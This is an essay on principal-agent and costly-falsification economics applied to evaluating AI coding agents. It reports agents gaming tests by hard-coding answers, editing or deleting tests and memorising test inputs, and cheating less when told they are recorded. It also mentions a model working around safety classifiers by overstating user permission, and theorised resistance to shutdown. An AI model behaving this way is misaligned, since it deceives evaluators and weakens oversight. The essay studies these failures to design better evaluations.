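# Costly state falsification and principal-agent theory applied to AI evaluation

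## Principals, agents and the signals between them

Principal-agent theory is the branch of economics that studies delegation between parties who know different things. A principal hands a task to an agent, as an employer does to an employee or shareholders do to a manager. The agent sees and does things that the principal cannot, so she has to decide whether to reward, trust or dismiss him based on whatever information reaches her. In the simplest models, the agent can misbehave only by shirking. In models of costly state falsification, he can also make the outcome look different from what it was, at some cost to himself. Economists who work on these models try to find rules under which honesty would still be his best choice.

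People who train and evaluate AI systems face the same kind of problem. Suppose a software company asks an AI agent to fix a faulty program. The fix's true quality, x, is how well the repaired program does what its users need. The company's evaluator cannot see x, only y, which consists of the test results and the agent's own write-up of its work. She accepts the fix if y looks good.

As Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpecBench*, coding agents now produce more code than any developer can review, so oversight is reduced to the automated test suite. Ghosh (2026) adds in *Truthgate* that the reward used to train these agents and the evidence used to evaluate them often depend on the same files, which the agent controls: the workspace it leaves behind, the logs it writes, and sometimes the transcript of its own session.

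### The basic vocabulary

The evaluator is the principal and the AI system is the agent. The test results and the write-up are signals, which are anything the principal observes and can base a reward or decision on. A hidden action is something the agent does that the principal doesn't observe, and hidden information is something the agent knows that the principal doesn't. Hidden actions lead to what economists call moral hazard, and information hidden before the deal leads to adverse selection.

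Ghosh's experiments show both hidden action and hidden information in a single run. The tasks came from a benchmark whose tests contradict the tasks' specifications, so a program can pass only by cheating. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 tasks, each time by writing a special case into the program to satisfy the faulty test. An evaluator who looks only at the result sees a pass but not the special case, which is the hidden action, or the contradiction between the test and the specification, which is the hidden information.

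An action can be hidden even if the agent does not conceal it. Ghosh collected 55 such cheats across three Claude models, and when the model then had to write a final report to the user, all 55 reports named the special case. Without being asked, Sonnet and Opus 5.5 mentioned it in none of their 52 cases, mostly because they wrote no visible text at all. A second model that read the reports caught every cheat. The action was therefore hidden only from a principal who did not ask or look. Economists also use the word this way. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes a principal who is "unable or unwilling to keep track" of what the agent does.

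The principal sets a rule that turns signals into consequences. Some consequences are decisions, such as accepting or discarding the fix. Others are transfers, which are payments or charges that change the agent's payoff without changing the decision. The simplest transfer rule is linear, with the reward rising by β for each extra unit of y.

The evaluator has to set the rule before the agent acts, and the agent has to be able to count on it. Economists call this commitment, and it is hard to sustain. An evaluator may announce that she will discard any fix that arrives with edited tests, then be tempted to accept one because it seems to work and the deadline is tomorrow.

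An example from Dütting and colleagues, retold as a repair job, shows precisely what the remaining terms mean. The agent can make no effort, ordinary effort or hard effort. The repair turns out to be worth 0, 1 or 7 to the principal, who sees the outcome but not the effort. She commits to paying 0, 1 and 3 for those outcomes, respectively.

| Effort | Cost to the agent | Chance of an outcome worth 1 | Chance of an outcome worth 7 | Expected pay | Pay minus cost |
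|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| Hard | 2 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 8/3 | 2/3 |

Under this rule, the agent does best by making an ordinary effort, so ordinary effort is incentive compatible and hard effort is not. Economists also call a rule incentive compatible when it makes honest and obedient behaviour the agent's best choice.

The first-best is what the principal would get if she knew everything the agent knows. Here she would ask for hard effort, which produces 6 on average, pay its cost of 2, and keep 4. Under the rule in the table, the agent makes an ordinary effort, which produces 4 on average, and she pays 2 and keeps 2. Most of that shortfall comes from her poor choice of rule. If she paid 3 for the best outcome and nothing for the others, the agent would be equally well off with hard or ordinary effort. Economists usually assume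 an agent breaks such a tie in the principal's favour, and she would then keep 3.5. No other rule does better while the effort stays hidden, so hidden effort accounts for the remaining 0.5 of the shortfall.

### Three ways to shape a signal

In that example the principal at least sees the true outcome, so the agent cannot make a repair worth 1 look like a repair worth 7. Coding agents, however, have several ways to make a low-value result look like a high-value one.

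An agent can direct all its effort to what is measured. Zhao and colleagues gave agents 30 large programming tasks with two sets of tests. The visible set checks each feature alone. In a database task, for example, one test covers joining tables and another covers grouping rows. The held-out set, which the agent never sees, combines these features in single queries, as the specification requires. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests but scored well below that on the held-out tests, and the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, meaning a high score earned in a way the designer did not intend. That seems too strong, because weaker models had larger gaps, which one would also expect if much of the shortfall came from failure to build a large system that holds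 together. In either case, the visible tests accurately measure the features they cover but do not cover enough of the specification.

An agent can also say something false, such as reporting that a bug is fixed when it is not. Developers watch for this. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. In the same document, Anthropic describes rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

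The agent can also alter the evidence. It can delete a failing test instead of fixing the bug, which is the opening example in *ImpossibleBench*, the benchmark behind Ghosh's tasks. It can also rewrite the log that a reviewer will later read. An agent can alter evidence without lying about it. In 9 of the 12 runs in Ghosh's pilot with a small open model, the agent edited the contradictory test and then said so in its report, in some cases saying it had corrected a typo.

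Hard-coding answers, the cheat that Sonnet used every time, fits less clearly among these. The test file is intact, the program returns the required value, and the agent may have said nothing untrue. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which catalogues the shortcuts of coding agents, accordingly lists fitting the program to visible tests separately from tampering with the tests, and in *EvilGenie* (2025) the agent can do either in one working directory. But without the hard-coded answer, a fix of that quality would not have passed. If falsification means making the signal differ from what the true outcome would have produced, hard-coding counts as falsification.

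In the basic models, y equals x unless the agent falsifies it, so the amount falsified is m = y − x. Creating m has a cost to the agent, which may come from effort, resources, the risk of a penalty or an aversion to lying, and γ sets the scale of that cost. The cost varies widely with the method. A false sentence takes almost no work to write, whereas one agent in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a lookup table of memorised test inputs.

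Much of the economics depends on these choices. Some models take the signal as given and let the agent choose only where to put its effort. Others allow any report at no cost, impose a cost for each unit of distance between y and x, or assume that only some kinds of agent can imitate others. Two models that look alike can lead to opposite advice for a principal because one of them excludes what her agent is doing.

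### Reward, release and permission

An AI developer applies at least three rules of this kind to the same system. During training, the reward depends on the signal. If the tests pass, the reward goes up, and training adjusts the system to do more of whatever came before. This reward is not quite pay, since it changes the agent instead of enriching it. Before release, an evaluation score depends on the signal, and people make decisions based on the score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for instance, describes the evaluations that the company ran before deployment. Afterwards, the developer sets permissions for the files, tools and accounts the system may use, and decides how closely to monitor it. OpenAI put its model GPT-6 Astra through an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use.

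Commitment is easy in training, where the rule is code that runs as written. It is much weaker at release, when the people who set the threshold can also move it. But all of these rules need an honest signal. According to NIST, the American standards institute, an evaluation's scoring function has to capture what the evaluator intended and resist gaming by the model under test. A scoring function can meet one of these requirements and fail the other.

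Deployment also roughly separates the two kinds of concealment. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, propose that a system presents adverse selection if it conceals what kind of system it is before deployment, and moral hazard if it withholds what it is doing afterwards. They concede that the line is blurrier than in economics, because nobody has said clearly what it would mean for a language model to enter a contract.

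### What the theory assumes about the agent

Economists write that an agent "prefers" one action to another and "chooses" the best. Applied to a machine, these words mean only that one can predict its behaviour by assuming it picks whatever action scores highest on some payoff. The mathematics is the same whether or not the machine feels anything or wants things in the way people do.

Whether AI systems meet even this weaker condition is an empirical question. Rauba and colleagues defend utility maximisation as a deliberate simplification, and argue that it suits AI agents better than people because developers train them to optimise an objective. But training on an objective does not guarantee that the finished system pursues that objective, or any single one. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) takes a more careful approach and measures how much an agent's behaviour changes when its incentives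 do.

Ghosh's results show how such a measurement might look and how hard it is to interpret. On 60 impossible tasks, Sonnet cheated 22 times. It cheated 6 times when the sentence "This session is recorded." was added to its instructions, and once when it was instead told not to special-case the tests, with no mention of anyone watching. The drop to 6 looks like a response to the risk of detection, but given the drop to 1, Sonnet may have been obeying instructions more than calculating that risk.

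Researchers also disagree about where a conflict of interest would come from. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, holds that AI systems have no values of their own, so conflict arises only because people cannot specify an objective completely and correctly. Rauba and colleagues cite experiments in which models seemed to acquire goals that nobody had given them. The source of the conflict matters a good deal to anyone who hopes to know the agent's payoff, but less for the formal models, which take that payoff as given.

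### How the comparison entered AI research

Later work most often credits *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield. They observe that an ideal contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts fall short because the parties cannot think of everything, drafting costs money, courts cannot verify some facts, and the parties sometimes leave a gap on purpose, expecting to fill it later. They argue that a reward function is also an incomplete contract, for much the same reasons, so a mismatch between the reward and what people want is normal and not just the result of careless engineering.

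Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over. A human worker on the same terms walks around the vase, because she understands that her contract implicitly requires it and that employers, courts and neighbours would hold the breakage against her. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need machines that can draw on outside norms in this way.

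They also distinguish two grades of strategic behaviour. A "weakly strategic" system does well by its stated reward where that reward differs from what people value. A "strongly strategic" system would resist changes to its reward, evade shutdown or manipulate the people in charge. The coding agent that hard-coded its answer need only be weakly strategic.

The robot in the story has hidden nothing, however, since anyone can see the vase on the floor. A missing clause is a different failure from a false signal, and the 2019 paper is mostly about missing clauses.

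By 2026 researchers had applied the framework in quite varied ways. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) calls the 2019 paper mostly conceptual and sets up an explicit optimisation problem in which the language model is the agent. In other work the agent is the company that sells the model and charges by the token. Rauba and colleagues also allow the principal to be an AI system that supervises others. Dütting and colleagues suggest paying a marketing agent by results instead of by the token.

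*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), the fullest legal treatment, argues that economists' account of principal-agent problems fits AI agents well, but that their remedies may not work. A user knows little about what an AI agent can do before deploying it, and may be unable to tell afterwards whether it did the job well or ethically. Bonuses and fines are less effective because an AI agent may not care about money. Close human supervision of a system that works faster than people can follow defeats the purpose of delegating to it. It is still disputed whether objections like these undermine the theory or only some of its applications.

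Kolt's other objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that incentives address motivation, while AI agents often fail because they lack competence. A customer-service agent that misstates company policy because it has never encountered a similar case is not shirking, and rewarding it for honesty would not teach it the policy.

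## Hidden action and effort that follows the measure

The simplest models of delegation assume that the agent can do the job and does not falsify the signal. Chance also affects the signal, so the principal cannot work out from it how hard the agent tried. These models show which evidence she should use and how strongly she should tie rewards to it. Versions with several tasks also show how an agent can earn high marks for poor work without forging anything.

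### Which signals are worth using

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) illustrates the model with a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine runs on average before it breaks down again. The principal earns money for as long as the machine runs. She sees the running time x but not the effort, and a long run may come from careful work or from luck.

The repairman is risk averse, so he prefers steady pay to a gamble with the same average. If the principal could watch him, she would specify his effort and pay a flat wage, so he would bear no risk. In Holmström's numerical case, the effort would be 1 and the wage 1/4. An unwatched repairman on a flat wage does nothing, so his pay has to rise with the machine's running time. The best contract pays (x/2 + 1/4)² for a running time of x. Under this contract, his effort falls to 1/2 and the machine runs half as long on average.

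Now suppose the principal can also see a second signal, y. Holmström proved that y is worth using exactly when it carries information about effort that x does not. In symbols, y is worthless if the joint probability of x and y, given effort a, splits into g(x, y) × h(x, a), so that effort and y never appear in the same factor. Otherwise, a contract that uses y can make both parties better off. This holds however noisy y is, as long as using it costs nothing, so even casual supervision has some value.

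A signal can be useful because it shows when luck affected the outcome. If the machine also contains a part that the repairman cannot affect, the best contract uses information about which part failed, and pays him more for the same running time when the failure was outside his control. Similarly, a record of a server outage would help explain why a coding agent failed a test.

The theorem does not quantify a signal's value, and Holmström notes that an informative signal may not help a principal who uses only simple contracts, such as linear ones. His proof also assumes that the agent has a single best response to the contract, which he admits is hard to verify. Even so, *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, a later paper on the theorem, describes it as the result that economists consider the most robust in the field. The assumption that matters most for AI is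 that only effort and chance affect y, and a log that the agent can rewrite violates it.

### How steeply to reward a noisy measure

In theory, the best contract can be very intricate. One extreme design pays a flat wage unless the result is disastrous, in which case it punishes the agent severely. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) explains why such fine-tuned schemes fail in practice. A salesperson with a monthly target will push sales into the next month once she has met the target or can no longer reach it. Under a linear contract, every extra sale is worth the same to her, so she gains nothing by moving it.

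Suppose the measure y equals effort e plus a random error with variance σ², and pay is a fixed sum plus βy. The agent works until the cost of a little more effort equals β. Bearing the risk costs him ½rβ²σ², where r is his risk aversion, and the principal has to cover that cost or he will refuse the job. The slope that maximises their joint gain is

β = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″),

where c″ is the rate at which the marginal cost of effort rises. If r, σ² and c″ all equal 1, the slope is 1/2. Tripling the variance lowers it to 1/4. If r is zero, the slope is 1 and the agent receives the full value of each extra unit he produces.

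It is hard to say what r would be for an AI system, but zero seems the natural starting value. Training usually aims to maximise average reward, which does not distinguish a steady reward from a variable one with the same average. Risk enters the formula through compensation for noisy rewards, which nobody has to give a model. A deployed system might still behave cautiously when outcomes are uncertain, but researchers would have to measure that.

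When r is zero, much of the single-task theory no longer applies. Harris and Raviv (1979) showed that a principal gains nothing by monitoring a risk-neutral agent's actions, because she can sell him the job for a fixed fee and let him keep whatever it produces. In the earlier example of a repair worth 0, 1 or 7, hard effort produces 6 on average and costs the agent 2, while ordinary effort produces 4 on average and costs him 1. If he paid a fee of 4 and kept the proceeds, he would average 0 from hard effort, −1 from ordinary effort and −4 from none, so he would work hard and she would get the first-best payoff. She lost 0.5 to hidden effort in that example only because she could not charge him.

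An AI system has no money to pay such a fee. A more serious problem, for any value of r, is that its developer can reward it with the full value of the outcome only if she can measure that value.

Risk aversion does matter for one popular remedy, hiding what will count. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study an agent with two tasks who alone knows which is easier for him. If the principal keeps secret which task she will reward more, a risk-averse agent hedges by working on both. If he is not risk averse enough, some openly announced contract serves her better. A risk-neutral agent treats a coin toss between two linear scoring rules as if it were the average of the two. A developer who randomises still gives both tasks some weight, but she cannot rely on the agent to hedge.

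### Several tasks and one measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents, who preferred a fixed wage, expected them to neglect whatever the tests don't measure, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

Suppose in the model that an extra unit of effort is worth B₁ on a measured task and B₂ on an unmeasured one, and that each extra unit on the measured task displaces s units from the other. If the measure is accurate, the best slope for the reward is β = B₁ − sB₂. With both tasks worth 1, the slope is 1/2 when s is 1/2 and zero when s is 1. In the second case, the opponents are right that the principal should not reward the measured task at all. The formula does not include the agent's risk aversion, r, so it also holds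 when r = 0.

In another of their examples, a homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but not his courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. The contractor enjoys a certain amount of work. If he is paid a fixed wage, he does that amount and divides his time as the homeowner asks, but any bonus for speed makes him put all his effort into speed. The fixed wage is therefore best even if he is risk neutral. This argument assumes that the agent will do some work without a reward and doesn't mind which part of it he does. A language model that writes decent code before anyone rewards it for passing tests is at least somewhat like this agent.

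Holmström and Milgrom also suggest that the principal give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones.

Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) gives another reason for weak incentives, which is that a precise measure can be misaligned. In Holmström's version, the principal values only activity 1, but the measure adds up activities 1 and 2. Each activity costs the agent half the square of the effort he puts into it. With slope β, he puts β into each, which produces β for the principal at a total cost of β². The net gain is 1/4 at a slope of 1/2 and zero at a slope of 1, compared with 1/2 if he could be trusted to do only activity 1. Holmström calls the second activity manipulation, and his real-world example is Wells Fargo, where managers under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts without their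 customers' knowledge.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalised this idea for AI. Their designer cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of them, and all the attributes compete for limited resources. They proved that if the optimisation converges, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. They also identified conditions under which the designer ends up arbitrarily badly off, provided an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

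In their example, a recommendation system balances advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can sum to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, reached when each is 5. A system that maximises only the first two raises them to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero, for a total of about 14.1. They propose repeatedly revising the objective as the neglected attributes decline.

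### Scored and unscored qualities

The robot in that model cares only about its stated objective. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) considers an agent that has also come to want some of what its principal wants. A task has N qualities, such as accuracy, clarity and safety, and the evaluation scores only K of them (K < N). Each quality qᵢ is worth wᵢ per unit to the principal. The agent has a fixed amount of effort to divide among the qualities, with diminishing returns on each.

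The agent behaves as if it maximised the principal's sum with altered weights, which Wang and Huang call effective weights:

- for a scored quality, λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ
- for an unscored quality, (1 − λ)wᵢ

Here rᵢ is the weight the score gives to quality i, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the score, rather than the values the agent has absorbed, drives the agent's behaviour.

The main theorem follows from dividing each effective weight by the true one. The ratio is 1 − λ for every unscored quality and larger for every scored one. Since the budget is fixed, effort moves from the unscored qualities to the scored ones, and the principal gets less than the first-best. Wang and Huang's proof of this result is sound for evaluations of this form.

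Suppose an agent divides an effort budget of 1 between two qualities. Each quality is worth 1 per unit, and effort e on either produces 2√e units. The score covers only one quality, with weight 1. The agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the effective weights, which are 1 for the scored quality and 1 − λ for the other. The table also includes the limiting cases λ = 0 and λ = 1.

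| λ | Effort on scored quality | Effort on unscored quality | Score | Value to the principal | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.79 | 2.68 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.99 | 2.19 | 23% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 29% |

The score rises down the table while the value falls. Holmström and Milgrom's advice also applies here. At λ = 0.5, cutting the score's weight from 1 to 0.1 reduces the loss from 5% to about 0.1%. But this works only because the agent in the model already cares about both qualities in the right proportion, and developers use scores largely because they cannot assume that.

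Wang and Huang call the ratio of effective to true weight the distortion index, Dᵢ, and propose computing it before deployment. They would take the score's weights from the gradients of the reward model (the network that assigns rewards in training), get the true weights from experts or users, and estimate λ by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. If human raters prefer pleasing answers to correct ones, for instance, the reward model will give user satisfaction too much weight, and the index will predict flattery.

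With a fixed budget, whether a scored quality gets more than its first-best effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other qualities. Their claim that this happens whenever the index exceeds 1 is therefore too strong. For example, suppose three qualities are equally valued, λ = 0.5, and the score gives them weights of 1.1, 10 and 0. The first has an index of 1.05, yet its share of the effort falls from a third to about 3.5% because the second gets nearly all of it.

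*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, implements an index based on this paper but with a different formula. A user labels each test with the qualities it targets, and the software calculates how far each quality's coverage falls below that of the best-covered quality. This is a useful check on a set of tests, but the formula omits λ and the principal's weights, so it cannot predict how much a given agent will respond to the gaps.

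### What a single score can cover

Wang and Huang present their theorem as covering every finite evaluation, but it fails when the evaluation produces one number equal to the principal's own valuation, Σwᵢqᵢ. Here K is 1 and N can be arbitrarily large, yet an agent that maximises any mixture of the score and the principal's values is maximising the principal's values. In the two-quality example, the agent splits its effort evenly at every λ, and the principal loses nothing.

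The theorem excludes this case only because its effective weights assume that each scored dimension is one of the original qualities and that the other qualities get no weight. The distortion therefore comes from leaving qualities unscored or giving them the wrong weight, not from the number of dimensions in the score.

This also undercuts their answer to the objection that a single end-to-end grader could judge all of an agent's work at once. They reply that a single number gives the agent only one direction to improve in and leaves the others uncontrolled. That is true, but if that direction matches what the principal values, the uncontrolled directions are only trade-offs she is indifferent to. A single number does discard most of the information about individual qualities, which she would need to diagnose a fault but not to reward the agent correctly.

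In practice, it is hard to get a holistic grader's weights right, which is Baker's problem again. If a grader detects both qualities but counts the first double, the principal would lose 5% even if the agent cared only about the score. If it misses the second quality, she would lose 29%. Any grader, human or machine, will miss qualities that leave no trace in the material it is given, and using a single overall mark does not fix that.

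### More tools and more capable agents

Wang and Huang also argue that reward hacking gets worse as agents gain tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to evaluate, such as whether the agent used it correctly, and many pairs of tools add another, such as whether the output of one suits the other. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 qualities and 100 tools give at least 5,050. Five checks per tool would cover at most 50 of the 55 qualities and 500 of the 5,050. They prove that, under these assumptions, the share of qualities covered, K/N, tends to zero whenever the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

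The assumption that each check covers one quality is questionable, because a single end-to-end test can exercise many pairs of features at once. The held-out tests in *SpecBench* do this by combining several features in one database query.

There is no proof that harm grows as coverage falls. Wang and Huang say that distortion increases with the unscored share, but the main theorem they cite does not establish this, and the claim is false in a simple case. If output is still 2√e, every true weight and every score weight equals 1, and λ = 0.5, the principal loses about 5% when the evaluation covers half the qualities, 3.5% when it covers a tenth and 0.5% when it covers a hundredth. The loss shrinks because the agent mostly follows the values it has absorbed when almost nothing is scored.

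The loss does grow if the evaluator scores fewer qualities but keeps the score weights adding up to the total of the true weights. The principal then loses about 80% when the score covers a hundredth of the qualities. Whether more tools mean more harm thus depends on how strongly the agent pursues the few things that the evaluator still checks. To help settle this, Wang and Huang suggest giving one model tool sets of different sizes and measuring the qualities that nobody scores.

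So far the agent has taken the evaluation as given. Wang and Huang conjecture that above some level of capability it would start to spend part of its budget degrading the evaluation, for example by producing work that is harder to assess. They reason that a weak agent gains too much from productive effort to divert any, while a strong one has run into diminishing returns. They also conjecture a "capability trap", a range in which a more capable agent leaves the principal worse off. They say that a proof would have to show how the net benefit of manipulation changes with capability.

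Capability can also hurt the principal without any tampering. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies agents that pursue a fixed, imperfect objective defined over outcomes. They prove that, under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent produces catastrophe, which they define roughly as doing much worse than an agent that acts at random. An objective good enough to avoid catastrophe would require an impractical amount of information about what the designer wants. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still gives valuable results.

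Wang and Huang's conjecture has a more basic gap than the missing proof. In their model, when a quality drops out of the score, the agent loses the reward it was earning for that quality. Degrading the evaluation would therefore lower the agent's payoff, so the agent would put no effort into it at any level of capability. The conjecture needs a different payoff, in which a degraded evaluator scores the same work higher than an intact one would.

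## Contracts when the agent can falsify the outcome at a cost

Lacker and Weinberg's *Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification* (1989) had already supplied the kind of payoff that Wang and Huang's conjecture requires, and added a cost to the agent for tampering. The paper is about two parties who want to share a risk.

The principal in their model is risk neutral, and her income is certain. The agent is risk averse and has a random income, such as a farmer's harvest. Both parties see the harvest the agent displays, but he can make it look different from what it was, at a cost that grows with the size of the lie. If the principal could trust the display, the agent would give her every sack above the average and she would make up any shortfall, so he would bear no risk. But under that contract he would keep every sack he hid.

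### Free lies and impossible lies

*Why Is There Debt?* (Lacker 1991) places the costly state falsification model between perfect information, where falsification is prohibitively costly, and pure private information, where it costs nothing.

He then considers a loan to a borrower who can hide grain for free but cannot display grain he does not have. The repayment cannot rise with the harvest, because the borrower would hide grain to pay less. It also cannot exceed the smallest possible harvest. If the harvest may be 10, 20 or 30 sacks, the lender can collect at most 10.

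The lender can collect more if the borrower has something else to lose. Suppose he owes 20 sacks, and after a harvest of 10 he must hand over all 10 plus tools worth 10 sacks to him. He gains nothing by pretending that a good harvest was bad. The tools are worth less to the lender than to him, so some value is lost whenever the harvest really is bad. But in Lacker's account, collateral serves mainly to keep the borrower honest and only secondarily to compensate the lender.

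It is harder to say what an AI agent could pledge. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* treats the continuation of the agent's identity as one possible incentive. This would work only if the prospect of losing that continuity changed the agent's behavior.

Between these extremes, Lacker and Weinberg first looked for the best contract that prevents all falsification. For a broad class of cost functions, that contract is constant over a range of low endowments, then rises by less than one unit for each extra unit of endowment. They also found that the best contract overall may involve some falsification, though never at the highest endowments. According to Clausen's *Moral Hazard with Counterfeit Signals* (2011), their summary was that falsification is ruled out if the agent is not too risk averse or if the falsification cost is not too convex, meaning that the cost of each further unit does not rise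 too steeply.

### How fast the reward can rise

An AI agent usually has reason to make a result look better instead of worse, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose the true outcome is x and the agent can show y = x + m at a cost of C(m). Showing y earns it a reward of R(y). Honesty is its best choice if

R(x + m) − R(x) ≤ C(m)

for every m it could choose. If we divide both sides by m and let m shrink towards zero, this becomes

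R′(x) ≤ C′(0).

The reward for each additional point of y must not exceed the marginal cost of falsifying it. If each point of inflation costs the agent 0.3, a developer can safely offer up to 0.3 per point. If she offers 0.5, the agent gains 0.2 on every fake point and will fake as many as it can.

When the marginal cost of falsification rises with m, an agent that falsifies at all continues until the next unit would cost as much as it gains. Casamatta (2011), in *Optimal Income Taxation with Tax Avoidance*, derives this condition for taxpayers, who, if they hide income, do so until the marginal cost of hiding another euro equals the marginal tax rate. Suppose instead that hiding costs 60 cents per euro, however much one hides, and that two people earn €20 and €100. The highest tax rate at which neither hides income is 60%. If the government shares the revenue equally, they end up with €44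 and €76. It could equalise their incomes at €60 each only if hiding a euro cost at least a euro.

*Optimal income taxation with tax avoidance and endogenous labor supply* (Casamatta, 2020) shows that the condition also holds when people who hide income can choose how hard to work. This matters for AI because a coding agent can usually raise its score either by doing the work or by faking the result.

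Checking the slope at a single point is not always enough to guarantee honesty, because the first inequality has to hold for large lies as well as small ones. Suppose falsification has a fixed cost F and further inflation is free. The agent is then honest only if the gap between its honest reward and the highest available reward is at most F, however gradually the reward rises in between. (Tests that only approve or reject also depend on a gap of this kind.) An agent that has found the file with the expected answers faces roughly this kind of fixed cost, since copying all of them takes little more effort than copying one.

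With a quadratic cost, C(m) = γm²/2, the marginal cost of falsification starts at zero, C′(0) = 0. Any reward that rises with y therefore induces some falsification, and the principal can only choose how much to tolerate.

### When the best rule tolerates some falsification

Even when a contract can prevent falsification, doing so is not always worthwhile. That depends on how costly one large lie is for the agent compared with several small ones.

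Suppose an agent inflates its true score of 60 to 80 at a cost of 4 and is paid 10. The principal could instead pay the agent 6 to show its true score of 60. The agent would be just as well off, and the principal would save 4. But an agent with a true score of 50 might then inflate its score to 60 to collect the 6.

If falsification costs 0.2 per point, that agent would net 4 from the new offer. But it could already net 4 under the old rule by going straight from 50 to 80, so the new offer gives it no extra reason to falsify. The same argument works whenever one large lie costs no more than two smaller ones that add up to it (subadditivity). *Optimal Nonlinear Income Taxation with Costly Tax Avoidance* (Grochulski, 2007) proves that, for a large class of such costs, nobody conceals income under the best tax.

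The argument fails if the cost is convex. Let m points of inflation cost m²/100. Going from 60 to 80 still costs 4, but going from 50 to 80 costs 9, which leaves the second agent a profit of 1 under the old rule. Going from 50 to 60 costs only 1, so the new offer would leave that agent a profit of 5. Rewarding the first agent for honesty therefore gives the second a much stronger incentive to lie.

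The general conclusion of *Costly Distortion of Information in Agency Problems* (Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare, 1995) is that a principal may do better by allowing some falsification than by preventing it all. The principal can write a contract that induces no falsification, but that contract may leave the agent with too large an information rent, which is the surplus the agent keeps because it has information the principal lacks. Allowing some falsification can reduce that rent enough to justify the waste.

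In Casamatta's tax model, people can hide income from the government at a cost. Suppose one person earns 100, another earns 200, and hiding an amount Δ costs Δ²/200. If the government could see their incomes and wanted equality, it would leave each with 150. Since it can't see them, it has to keep the richer person from hiding 100 and passing as the poorer one. Hiding 100 costs 50, so the richer person's tax can exceed the poorer person's by at most 50.

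Suppose instead that the poorer person declares 80, and any other declaration is taxed as heavily as a declaration of 200. Hiding 20 costs the poorer person only 2. The richer person would have to hide 120 to declare 80, which would cost 72, so the taxes can now differ by 72.

| Poorer person's declaration | Largest honest difference in tax | Poorer person keeps | Richer person keeps | Wasted on hiding |
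|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (true) | 50 | 125 | 175 | 0 |
| 80 (false) | 72 | 134 | 164 | 2 |

The richer person's rent over the 150 falls from 25 to 14, and the total waste is 2. Nobody in this economy earns 80, so the government knows the declaration is false, but it accepts it anyway. Clausen notes that the best contracts in this literature sometimes have agents report impossible states. He also cites later work that found the best contracts involve falsification when executives can manipulate their company's earnings.

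Casamatta (2011) finds that, with a continuous spread of incomes, only people in the middle should hide income, and only if hiding the first euro costs little enough. The richest and poorest declare truthfully. Distorting the declaration at a given income helps the government move money from people above that income to people below it, and at either end of the range one of those groups has almost no one in it.

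A developer should be cautious about taking this as advice, because the calculation counts only the resources spent on faking as waste and assumes that the principal knows exactly how to read a padded report. A padded safety report may mislead people who never saw the scoring rule. The framework in *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) is more flexible because it lets the designer's payoff depend on the falsification itself as well as on the resulting decisions.

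### Paying for evidence that is hard to fake

Clausen reaches the opposite conclusion about tolerance in a model where the agent can replace a bad signal with a counterfeit but cannot fully control what the counterfeit looks like. In his simplest example, an agent who shirks always produces signal A. An agent who works, at a cost of 1, produces A, B or C with equal probability. The agent can turn an A into a B at no cost.

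Without that trick, B and C would be equally good evidence of work, and the cheapest contract would reward them equally. If we measure rewards by their value to the agent and set its outside option to zero, the agent would get 0 for A and 1.5 for either B or C. With the trick, the best contract that prevents fraud gives 0 for A, 0 for B and 3 for C. The agent gets nothing extra for B because it may be fake. The reward for A is no lower than the reward for B, because otherwise the agent would turn every A into a B.

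The principal gains nothing here by tolerating fraud. If she expects the agent to turn A into B, she can pay for A what she would have paid for B. Clausen shows that this substitution works much more generally, provided the agent cannot go on to suppress a signal that could itself be counterfeit. If counterfeiting is risky or costly, the principal does strictly better by preventing it.

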